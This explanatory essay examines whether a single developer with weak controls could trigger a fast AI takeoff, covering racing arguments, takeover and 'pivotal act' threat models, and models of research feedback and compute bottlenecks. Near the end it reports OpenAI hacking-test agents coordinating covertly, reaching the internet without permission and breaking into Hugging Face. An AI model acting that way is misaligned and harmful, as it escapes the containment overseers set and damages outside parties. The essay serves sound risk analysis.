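# Fast AI takeoff, weak controls and the race to be first

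## What the argument claims

A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a single incautious company or government could bring about a dangerous jump in AI capability, even if nearly every other developer is cautious. People who hold this view usually add that competition makes such a developer likely, since caution takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Similar reasoning appears in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rules that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses to manage catastrophic risk.

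### Terms

*Developer* means a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI systems or is close to doing so. This includes OpenAI and Google, but not a hospital that uses their models to analyse its scans.

*Controls* are the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system's behaviour, use, security and rate of development within limits judged safe. Examples include filters that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, defences against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and a decision to postpone the next training run. A *developer with weak controls* is one whose controls are inadequate for the capability of the systems it builds, so a company could keep all its safeguards and still end up with weak controls by training a stronger model. For models that could help a science graduate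 make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could stand in for the few experts able to develop a new one, it recommends security that even a well-resourced team would probably fail to break.

*Automated AI research* is AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Anthropic, for instance, asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 the then unreleased Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster. Lines of code are a cruder measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

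A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or less, too quickly for institutions to respond while it happens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment that shows why responding would be hard. The events of the last hundred years happen in ten, but people still think, sleep and hold meetings at their old speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes of that to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The thought experiment spreads its events over a decade, whereas a fast takeoff would fit the decisive rise in AI capability into part of a year.

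The *lead* is how far the first developer is ahead of the second, measured in months or in capability. If one company finishes a model in January that its nearest rival can match only in July, the lead is six months. A *race to the bottom* is a process in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others have done so or may do so. For example, one company might cut its testing before release from eight weeks to four. A rival that fears missing the market then cuts to three, and the first company cuts to two. A rumour that a rival is about to cut its testing could start the same process.

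### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Automated AI research can make capability rise very fast.
2. Adequate controls cost time.
3. Competition rewards whoever skips them.
4. So some developer will skip them.
5. That one developer's system can endanger everyone.

The case for very fast progress rests on a feedback loop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, describes a company whose model has become better than its best engineers at improving AI, which gives the company a strong incentive to hand its research over to the model. Training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one, so the company can run many copies in parallel to work on their own successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses trends from early 2025 to estimate roughly how fast AI research effort could grow. The cost of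 running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, those trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human research effort. If the two were equal at the start of a year, AI would be supplying about 24 times as much research effort as humans by the end.

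More research effort does not bring a proportional gain in results, however. Anthropic makes this point when it defines the "dramatic acceleration" that its policy is meant to detect as a doubling of the rate of progress, which is harder to achieve than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring two such gains, or 81-fold. Whether automated research can keep raising the rate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and on how much a shortage of computing power delays the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at the US AI Safety Institute, thought runaway self-improvement was possible but a slow ramp-up was more likely.

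The least disputed step is that controls take time, and company rules are written on that assumption. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise would be unnecessary if controls could always be ready without a delay. Outside reviewers alone have 30 days to comment on one of the company's risk reports. The time spent on controls lowers the *hazard*, meaning the rate, per unit of time, at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. Some measures cause no delay, so the premise applies only to those that do. When capability improves twice as fast, a month of extra testing gives up twice as much progress. Deliberately developing capability more slowly than is possible, so that safety work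 can keep up, is called *pacing*. A developer therefore gives up the most progress by pacing when research is fastest, which is also when pacing seems most needed.

Anthropic thinks competition could reward developers that don't adopt strong controls. Its earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this has not happened yet. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 that a halt by one company would only change who was in front. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a blunter reading of the prospectus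 for the company's share offering, which is that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Employees of several AI companies described the same pressure in an open letter that July.

These are the views of people inside the race, and a company that wants to keep going benefits from the belief that stopping is pointless. The premise is also incomplete, because a developer that causes a catastrophe suffers from it too. A developer therefore has an incentive to skip controls only if it expects to keep most of the gains and bear a small share of the harm, or if it underestimates the risk. Both conditions are plausible, but neither follows from competition alone.

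The step from "competition rewards it" to "some developer will do it" rests partly on the number of developers. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of skipping adequate controls over some period, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10 per cent, this is about 47 per cent for six developers and 72 per cent for twelve. Supporters of the argument are therefore unmoved by evidence that most developers behave well. The figures are only illustrative, though, and real developers do not decide independently, since a law could keep them all careful or a race to the bottom could make them all careless. The earlier steps support only a probability, which grows with the number of developers and the pressure on each, so the "will" in the fourth premise is too strong.

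According to the last premise, one company's carelessness is a danger to people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic writes that automated AI research by itself could speed up progress so much that the other threats on its list arrive in quick succession, including new biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage the people relying on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds the risk of a takeover by whoever controls the superhuman system. That person or group would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the rest of the world. A dangerous capability could also reach many more people through *diffusion*, its spread from the first developer to followers by publication, imitation, open release or theft. Careful developers and governments might still achieve *containment*, which means preventing or limiting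 the harm from a system built by a developer with weak controls.

The fourth and fifth premises also have to be true of the same developer. A laboratory two years behind the frontier may have very weak controls but no system that could cause large-scale harm. Only developers with both weak controls and a sufficiently dangerous system count, and there may be far fewer of them than six or twelve.

### Three questions

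Discussions of the argument often run together three questions, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others untouched.

The premises describe how a developer with weak controls could cause a fast takeoff, but they don't establish whether a careful developer could cause one too. Automated research works as well in a company with good filters and well-guarded weights as in one without them. A careful company also doesn't always notice when its research speeds up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites a line that Anthropic added to its prospectus on 2 November 2026, admitting that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration of its own research until afterwards. The question is most useful when it is limited to controls on behaviour, use and security. The full definition of controls also includes limits on the rate of development, so any developer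 whose systems took off within months could be said to have weak controls for that reason alone. If a developer with sound controls on behaviour, use and security could still set off a fast takeoff, bringing the worst developers up to the standard of the best would leave much of the danger in place.

Whether one such developer is enough to cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and it depends less on the speed of progress than on what everyone else can do in response. A careless developer with a one-month lead has rivals with nearly the same tools, who may be able to detect and block what its system does. If the lead widens every week, there may be nobody who can stop the developer. Luck also matters, because weak controls make disaster more likely but not certain.

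The argument also claims that racing makes a developer with weak controls likely. This claim concerns how people and organisations behave, so it needs a different kind of evidence, drawn from experiments, other industries and the record of the AI companies. Competition is one of several possible causes of weak controls. A state programme with no rival might neglect them because its leaders do not believe in the danger, or because nobody on the staff knows how to test for it. A fierce race might also leave controls intact if customers insisted on them or a regulator could shut down any developer that dropped them. An agreement that ended the race would remove only the carelessness that the race had caused.

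### The position in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's staff and internal data. METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. On 10 November Anthropic stated, in an amendment to its prospectus that Zinner quotes, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, the doubling described above.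 It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on a speed-up observed in current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A doubling is still far from a fast takeoff, and the concern is that the gains will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Faster progress does not necessarily mean immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, while thinking it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had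 found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers.

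## How the argument has been stated

The five premises combine claims made separately by different authors, who disagree about which developer poses the danger. Some worry about whoever finishes first, and others about a company that catches up two years later. A more recent group worries about governments that would rather take a risk than lose the race.

### Early versions: one race or many projects

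Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the racing part of the argument its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on collaboration, Bostrom argued that if several projects are close to success and the first will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. In his model, a team's performance depends on its capability and on a penalty for its safety precautions, so if two teams are equally able, the one that takes fewer precautions wins. The danger doesn't require an unusually reckless team, because all the teams take fewer precautions and the danger comes from whichever finishes first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked the idea out mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016),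 assuming that the first AI would be powerful enough to transform the world.

The reading group's notes point out a gap in Bostrom's description. If precautions did nothing to benefit the team taking them, no team would take any, even without rivals. But a team gains nothing by winning with a system it cannot control, so it may accept a smaller chance of winning in exchange for a better outcome if it wins. Competition would then produce less safety than people want, though not necessarily the minimum. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in the summary, doubted that safety and capability are always opposed. Customers might prefer companies they trust, and an AI designed to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. These objections make it less likely that competition would reduce safety to nothing, but it could still do some damage.

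Dewey (2015) argued in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if every AI project carries some risk of a fast takeoff that destroys humanity, the chance of survival falls exponentially as projects accumulate, until something ends the period of risk. This argument does not assume a single winner. Even careful projects add to the total risk, though presumably by less. Dewey also argued that any effective strategy must allow for the possibility that many projects cannot or will not put robust controls in place.

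Dewey thought four kinds of strategy could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination, an AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain the necessary power, and some other decisive technological advantage. The last three work only if one actor, human or artificial, becomes strong enough to stop everyone else.

### Yudkowsky's time limit

The starkest statement of the idea that one careless latecomer is enough to cause catastrophe is point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism published in 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as a capable human. In point 4, Yudkowsky is responding to people who think the world could simply decide not to build it. He writes that two years after the leading actor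 becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back together, he argues, they only delay the time limit.

Yudkowsky's reason is that the means of building AGI keep spreading. GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, are already everywhere. Researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing the improvements, so followers can use many of them without doing the research. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to build today, and that better chips and better algorithms each halve the requirement every year. The system would take 25,000 chips after one year and 6,250 after two. An agreement among the few companies that own 100,000 chips would not then stop a company with 7,000 from building it. Yudkowsky concludes that restraint could remove the time limit only if hardware and software progress both stopped completely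 everywhere on Earth.

Yudkowsky's argument hardly depends on competition. The followers in point 4 only have to become able to build the system and care too little about the danger. They don't neglect safety to get ahead of anyone. His example was Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, whose leaders he accused of disdaining all talk of AGI safety. His conclusion would still hold if the race ended but chips and research papers kept spreading.

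The followers also limit what a careful leader can do. Yudkowsky argues that if the leader builds only an AI too weak to be dangerous, a less careful laboratory could still build a stronger one six months later. He therefore thinks the leader needs a "pivotal use" for its AI, an act drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he says he does not advocate. An AI capable of that would be extremely dangerous, and its builders would have to get *alignment*, making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, right on the first critical try. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to manage this in the time available. In his version of the argument, every developer therefore has weak controls, and the careful ones differ mainly in being willing to hold back.

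Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compares strategies that need the support of a majority with "local" ones that need only a small group with enough money. Yudkowsky thought the local ones were usually more plausible, because building a mass movement takes years and most movements fail.

Point 4 includes no calculation to support its figures of two years and five actors, and other points in the list put the gap before the next developer arrives at six months, a year or three years. The general claim that followers catch up could still hold with different numbers, but it makes delay sound less useful than it is. If the problem is that alignment takes longer than followers need to catch up, an extra year is valuable as long as somebody spends it on alignment.

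### Bensinger's fifty companies

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, argues in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* that this argument assumes very little about people. One assumption is that if fifty random large AI companies are able to use dangerous AGI, at least one will. If each company had an independent chance of about 1.4 per cent of using it, at least one would be more likely than not to do so. The other assumption is that humanity does not reliably become wiser and work harder in proportion to the size of a problem. Bensinger calls such claims weak because they assert so little that they are hard to deny.

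The premise is a stronger assumption when fewer companies have the ability. With three, each would need a chance of about 21 per cent. The companies at the frontier are also not a random sample. They may understand the danger better than most, or they may have reached the frontier because they worry about it less.

Almost everything else in the argument then depends on technology. Among fifty large airlines, at least one probably skimps on maintenance, but that endangers only its own passengers. For one careless AI company to cause a worldwide catastrophe, Bensinger's argument requires AGI to be so dangerous that one company's use of it is enough. It also requires AGI to run on a computer of ordinary size, and hardware and software to improve and spread by default. He accepts that these are strong claims. People's character still matters at the margin. Two people who disagree about how readily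 Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk might also disagree about whether a well-intentioned project has eight months or twelve for its pivotal act.

In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that only an American effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, and he did not expect one. According to Bensinger, he later softened this strong claim somewhat after hearing an argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. Advanced chips depend on a single supply chain that runs through one maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML, so locking down AI chips might take only as much cooperation as the First World War did. That would slow the spread of hardware, but published algorithms would keep spreading.

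The claim about alignment could also be wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks aligning roughly human-level AI could be extremely hard, but he suggests in *Success without dignity* that it might also be easy and take few resources. If so, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and put people in a good position to deal with the rest. One of the fifty companies could still be careless, but its system would be badly outnumbered. Karnofsky can therefore accept Bensinger's view of people and still be much more hopeful.

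### Governments that would rather gamble than lose

The version of the argument about states explains why someone who understands the danger would go ahead anyway, which Yudkowsky and Bensinger do not. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, when scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A risk of 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times higher.

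*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a government could decide to take such a risk. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it puts the chance that China will build superintelligence at 20 per cent, which would lead either to loss of control or to a decisive Chinese military advantage. American officials consider those two outcomes equally bad, so they choose to build because it carries the lower risk.

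The result depends heavily on the assumption that extinction and defeat are equally bad. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, holding back would be the better choice for any official who thought extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The choice would also change if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman argue that two well-informed states would both prefer not to build, and that each would race only if it expected the other to.

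Falling behind is intolerable only if the winner gains a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage requires an extremely rapid jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. A jump that fast would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Governments that expect a fast takeoff therefore have the strongest reason to race towards one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, coming second is less disastrous and the gamble of racing is harder to justify.

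*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) brings much of this together. It warns of a race to the bottom between states, which is harder to stop than one between companies because no regulator stands above the states. It also describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Suppose five governments sincerely try to judge whether a training run is safe. If four decide that it is too dangerous but the fifth wrongly concludes that it is safe, the run goes ahead. This could happen even if the governments were neither greedy nor rivals, so an end to racing would not remove the problem. The ability to act alone can also help, since one country that learned how to align AI could give the method to all the others. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union during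 the Cold War about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

It is less clear whether states are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet seems determined to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the American government has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the United States were determined to win. China could still start racing if it came to believe that a race was under way. The paper also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey is decent evidence that careless developers exist, but it does not show how many of the projects could build anything dangerous.

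### "First", "any" and "pace-setter" versions

In what can be called the "first" version of the argument, the developer that reaches superintelligence first decides the outcome for everyone. Bostrom's race and the model by Armstrong and colleagues are both examples. In this version, a careless company in fourth place does no harm unless skipping controls puts it in first place. Some people who fear that a careless developer will win want to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose case Rendall and colleagues dispute, wanted the United States to build a lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety.

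In the "any" version, the order of arrival matters much less, because every developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability can cause the catastrophe. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Dewey all argue along these lines. Hendrycks and colleagues think even one person who released a capable AI agent without safeguards could cause it. A careful leader gains time, but somebody has to use that time to stop the developers behind it or protect the world from what they build.

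In the "pace-setter" version, the least careful developer does damage by making its rivals hurry, and the catastrophe may come from a rival that would otherwise have taken its time. This fear appears in Anthropic's sentence about the developers with the weakest protections and in the story of officials who accept a double-digit risk. The pace-setter does not need to have a dangerous system of its own, or even to exist, because American officials who wrongly believed that China was racing would have the same reason to cut corners.

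The versions disagree about what would happen if a leading company with a three-month lead stopped work for six months. In the "first" version, the pause could let someone less careful win, whereas a company with a year's lead could pause and still be ahead. In the "any" version, the pause removes one source of danger for six months but barely slows the followers, except where they were learning from the leader. In the "pace-setter" version, the result depends on whether the rivals slow down too or keep going. The same evidence can also support one version and weaken another. If followers usually catch up within months, the winner is less likely to decide everything, but more developers will soon be able to cause a catastrophe.

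## Whether a developer with weak controls is necessary or sufficient

In all three versions of the argument, the danger comes from a careless developer. A fast takeoff, however, depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this feedback, and their models include no measure of how careful the developer is.

### When research feeds on itself

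The simplest models track *software*, meaning the algorithms, data and code that determine how much a developer gets out of its chips. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The key number in these models is *r*, the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the research makes software four times as good, while if *r* is 0.5, it takes four times the research to make software twice as good.

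Suppose that AI does all the research and the developer gets no new chips. To double its software, the developer must multiply its research total by 2^(1/*r*), so every doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But it also has twice as many AI researchers as it had last time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good, and the time they take depends enormously on *r*:

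| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 (accelerating) | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 (constant) | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 (slowing) | 27 years |

If *r* stayed at 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 21 months, which is physically impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects this. He points to the *generation time*, the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, so he expects explosive progress to end when developers can't shorten it any further. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence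 explosion?*, although developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

Progress could also be very fast for a while with an *r* below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates *r* from the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. If that speed-up is tenfold, the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. Even with an *r* of 0.7, software would then double seven times in about a year before the slowdown became severe.

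A large jump is conceivable because a developer could run so many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. Once AI matches expert researchers at a similar running cost, the company could therefore have the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

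However, having more researchers does not necessarily mean having better ones. Ord calls the process in these models a "labour explosion", because AI can do a growing amount of work on the same chips. He regards it as a lower bound, since a developer could also use the research to make its systems more intelligent. This is reasonable if the systems are already as good as human experts, but if they are weaker, adding more of them might achieve very little.

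### Published estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the growth in published papers with the improvement in software. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and the widest of the three is 0.38 to 2.71. Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. For example, a count of papers on language leaves out ideas from computer vision that language models depend on. When Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers, they got an *r* of about 0.96.

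Chan and colleagues use the estimates based on papers to calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way. Their calculation assumes, however, that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. As Ord explains it, the standard theory allows at most a doubling, because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. With that limit and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

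Other estimates are similar. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a figure of about 1.25 for software, from a study by Erdil and colleagues that covered areas such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the same study and concludes that explosive growth in software is plausible, though the evidence is inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

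These estimates describe a world in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI that does only part of the research already improves itself enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In their rough calibration, progress keeps accelerating if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

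Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the actual gain has averaged at most about 9 per cent a point. They spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and they think even that fourfold figure is very likely too high. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise, and they think the effect of each point is growing.

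AI might also improve faster at only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be best at improving algorithms where a computer can check the result, and some of those algorithms can improve only a little. Code that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. AI research could then speed up for a while but slow down again before the systems became superhuman at much else.

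### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Testing ideas in AI takes chips, so twenty million AI researchers sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of AI research. If that share reflects how much computing contributes to the research, and the developer adds researchers but no chips, the effective *r* falls by two-thirds. Their highest central estimate of *r* would then drop from 1.9 to about 0.63, so progress would slow down.

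That calculation assumes that researchers can make up for missing chips moderately well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits what any number of researchers can do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to staff.

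Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two reasonable models. When they counted raw computing power, σ came out at 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not stop the feedback. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ came out at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. These data aren't enough to show which model is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

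One reply is that a mild bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration but could still allow a fast takeoff first. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year's progress would take 12 days. A thousandfold increase in researchers would speed it up about ten times, if researchers and chips start with equal weight.

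A commenter on the post argued that the ratio of researchers to chips has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simplest form of the objection, but less so if research depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those experiments need more chips as models grow. Researchers can get round this by learning from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, they can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage only raises the limit. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives some reason to doubt that it would. His team found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing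 to find and test.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two members of Cunningham's group reviewed the possible bottlenecks. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems the right conclusion from such thin data, but it falls well short of showing that such an acceleration is likely.

### A careful developer could set one off

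The value of *r* depends on how quickly good ideas run out, and the bottleneck depends on how much researchers can learn from the chips they have. Neither depends on how careful the developer is, so a company with perfect security and obedient AI would accelerate under the same conditions as a negligent one.

Controls do make some difference to the timing. If a careful developer reserves a fifth of its AI researchers for safety work that doesn't improve capability, every doubling takes 1.25 times as long. With an *r* of 2, the ten doublings in the table would take 25 months instead of 20, and each would still be shorter than the last. Human review may slow progress more. If people spend a month checking each new system before it can work on the next one, the generation time can't fall below a month. By Ord's reasoning this rules out infinite growth, but each system could still be a bigger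 improvement than the last, so a fixed review period might not prevent a fast takeoff.

A limit on how fast AI capabilities improve would prevent a fast takeoff. Ord mentions caps on the increase in capability per month and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limits of this kind. Weak controls are therefore necessary for a fast takeoff only if controls include a limit on speed.

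Carelessness doesn't guarantee a takeoff either. A careless developer with few chips, or in a world where *r* is 0.7, may end up with slow progress and badly guarded systems. OpenAI's controls failed in an incident that Chan and colleagues describe, but no takeoff followed. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to do in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

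A takeoff could endanger everyone else even if the developer had strong security and well-behaved models. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture and administer each dose of a vaccine. A state could also use perfectly obedient AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

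### How the odds grow with the number of developers

In the "any" version of the argument, one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose *n* developers can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe through weak controls. As before, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance is 27 per cent for three developers, 65 per cent for ten and 99.5 per cent for fifty, the number of developers in Bensinger's example.

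Real developers are not independent, which lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose governments are equally likely to enforce strict rules, which cut *p* to 2 per cent, or lax ones, which raise it to 18 per cent. The average *p* is still 10 per cent, but with ten developers the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 65 to 52 per cent. If all the developers always behaved identically, that chance would be 10 per cent however many there were.

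Containment also lowers the odds. If careful developers and governments have a chance *c* of containing each dangerous system, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*. The table compares these cases, with *p* averaging 10 per cent in each.

| Assumption | 3 developers | 10 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no containment | 27% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Strict or lax rules with equal chance, no containment | 25% | 52% | 82% |
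| All behave identically, no containment | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent, half of cases contained | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| Independent, nine-tenths of cases contained | 3% | 10% | 39% |

With fifty developers, containment has to be very reliable to matter much. Stopping half the cases barely lowers the chance of disaster, and stopping nine in ten still leaves it at 39 per cent. With three developers, the same nine-in-ten success rate leaves a 3 per cent chance. Keeping the number of capable developers small could therefore do as much good as a large improvement in containment, if it didn't also make the remaining developers less careful.

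The lower figures for correlated behaviour are only partly reassuring. When developers are careless together, there may be no careful ones able to contain the damage, so *c* would be lowest when containment was most needed. Containment can also fail for everyone at once. If the available defences are equally likely to work against every dangerous system or against none, the figure for ten developers is 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if each system has a separate even chance of being contained.

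### Well-meaning developers can still get it wrong

Greed and fear of rivals explain only part of *p*. Rendall and colleagues see the unilateralist's curse at work when several well-meaning governments decide separately whether to go ahead with a training run. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem.

In the model, each agent estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has a 16 per cent chance of overestimating the value enough to act. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. The most optimistic agent effectively makes the decision, even if the average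 estimate is excellent. In 1859, for example, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits, believing they could do little harm. His misjudgement was enough to cause harm, even though many other people could have released rabbits and hadn't.

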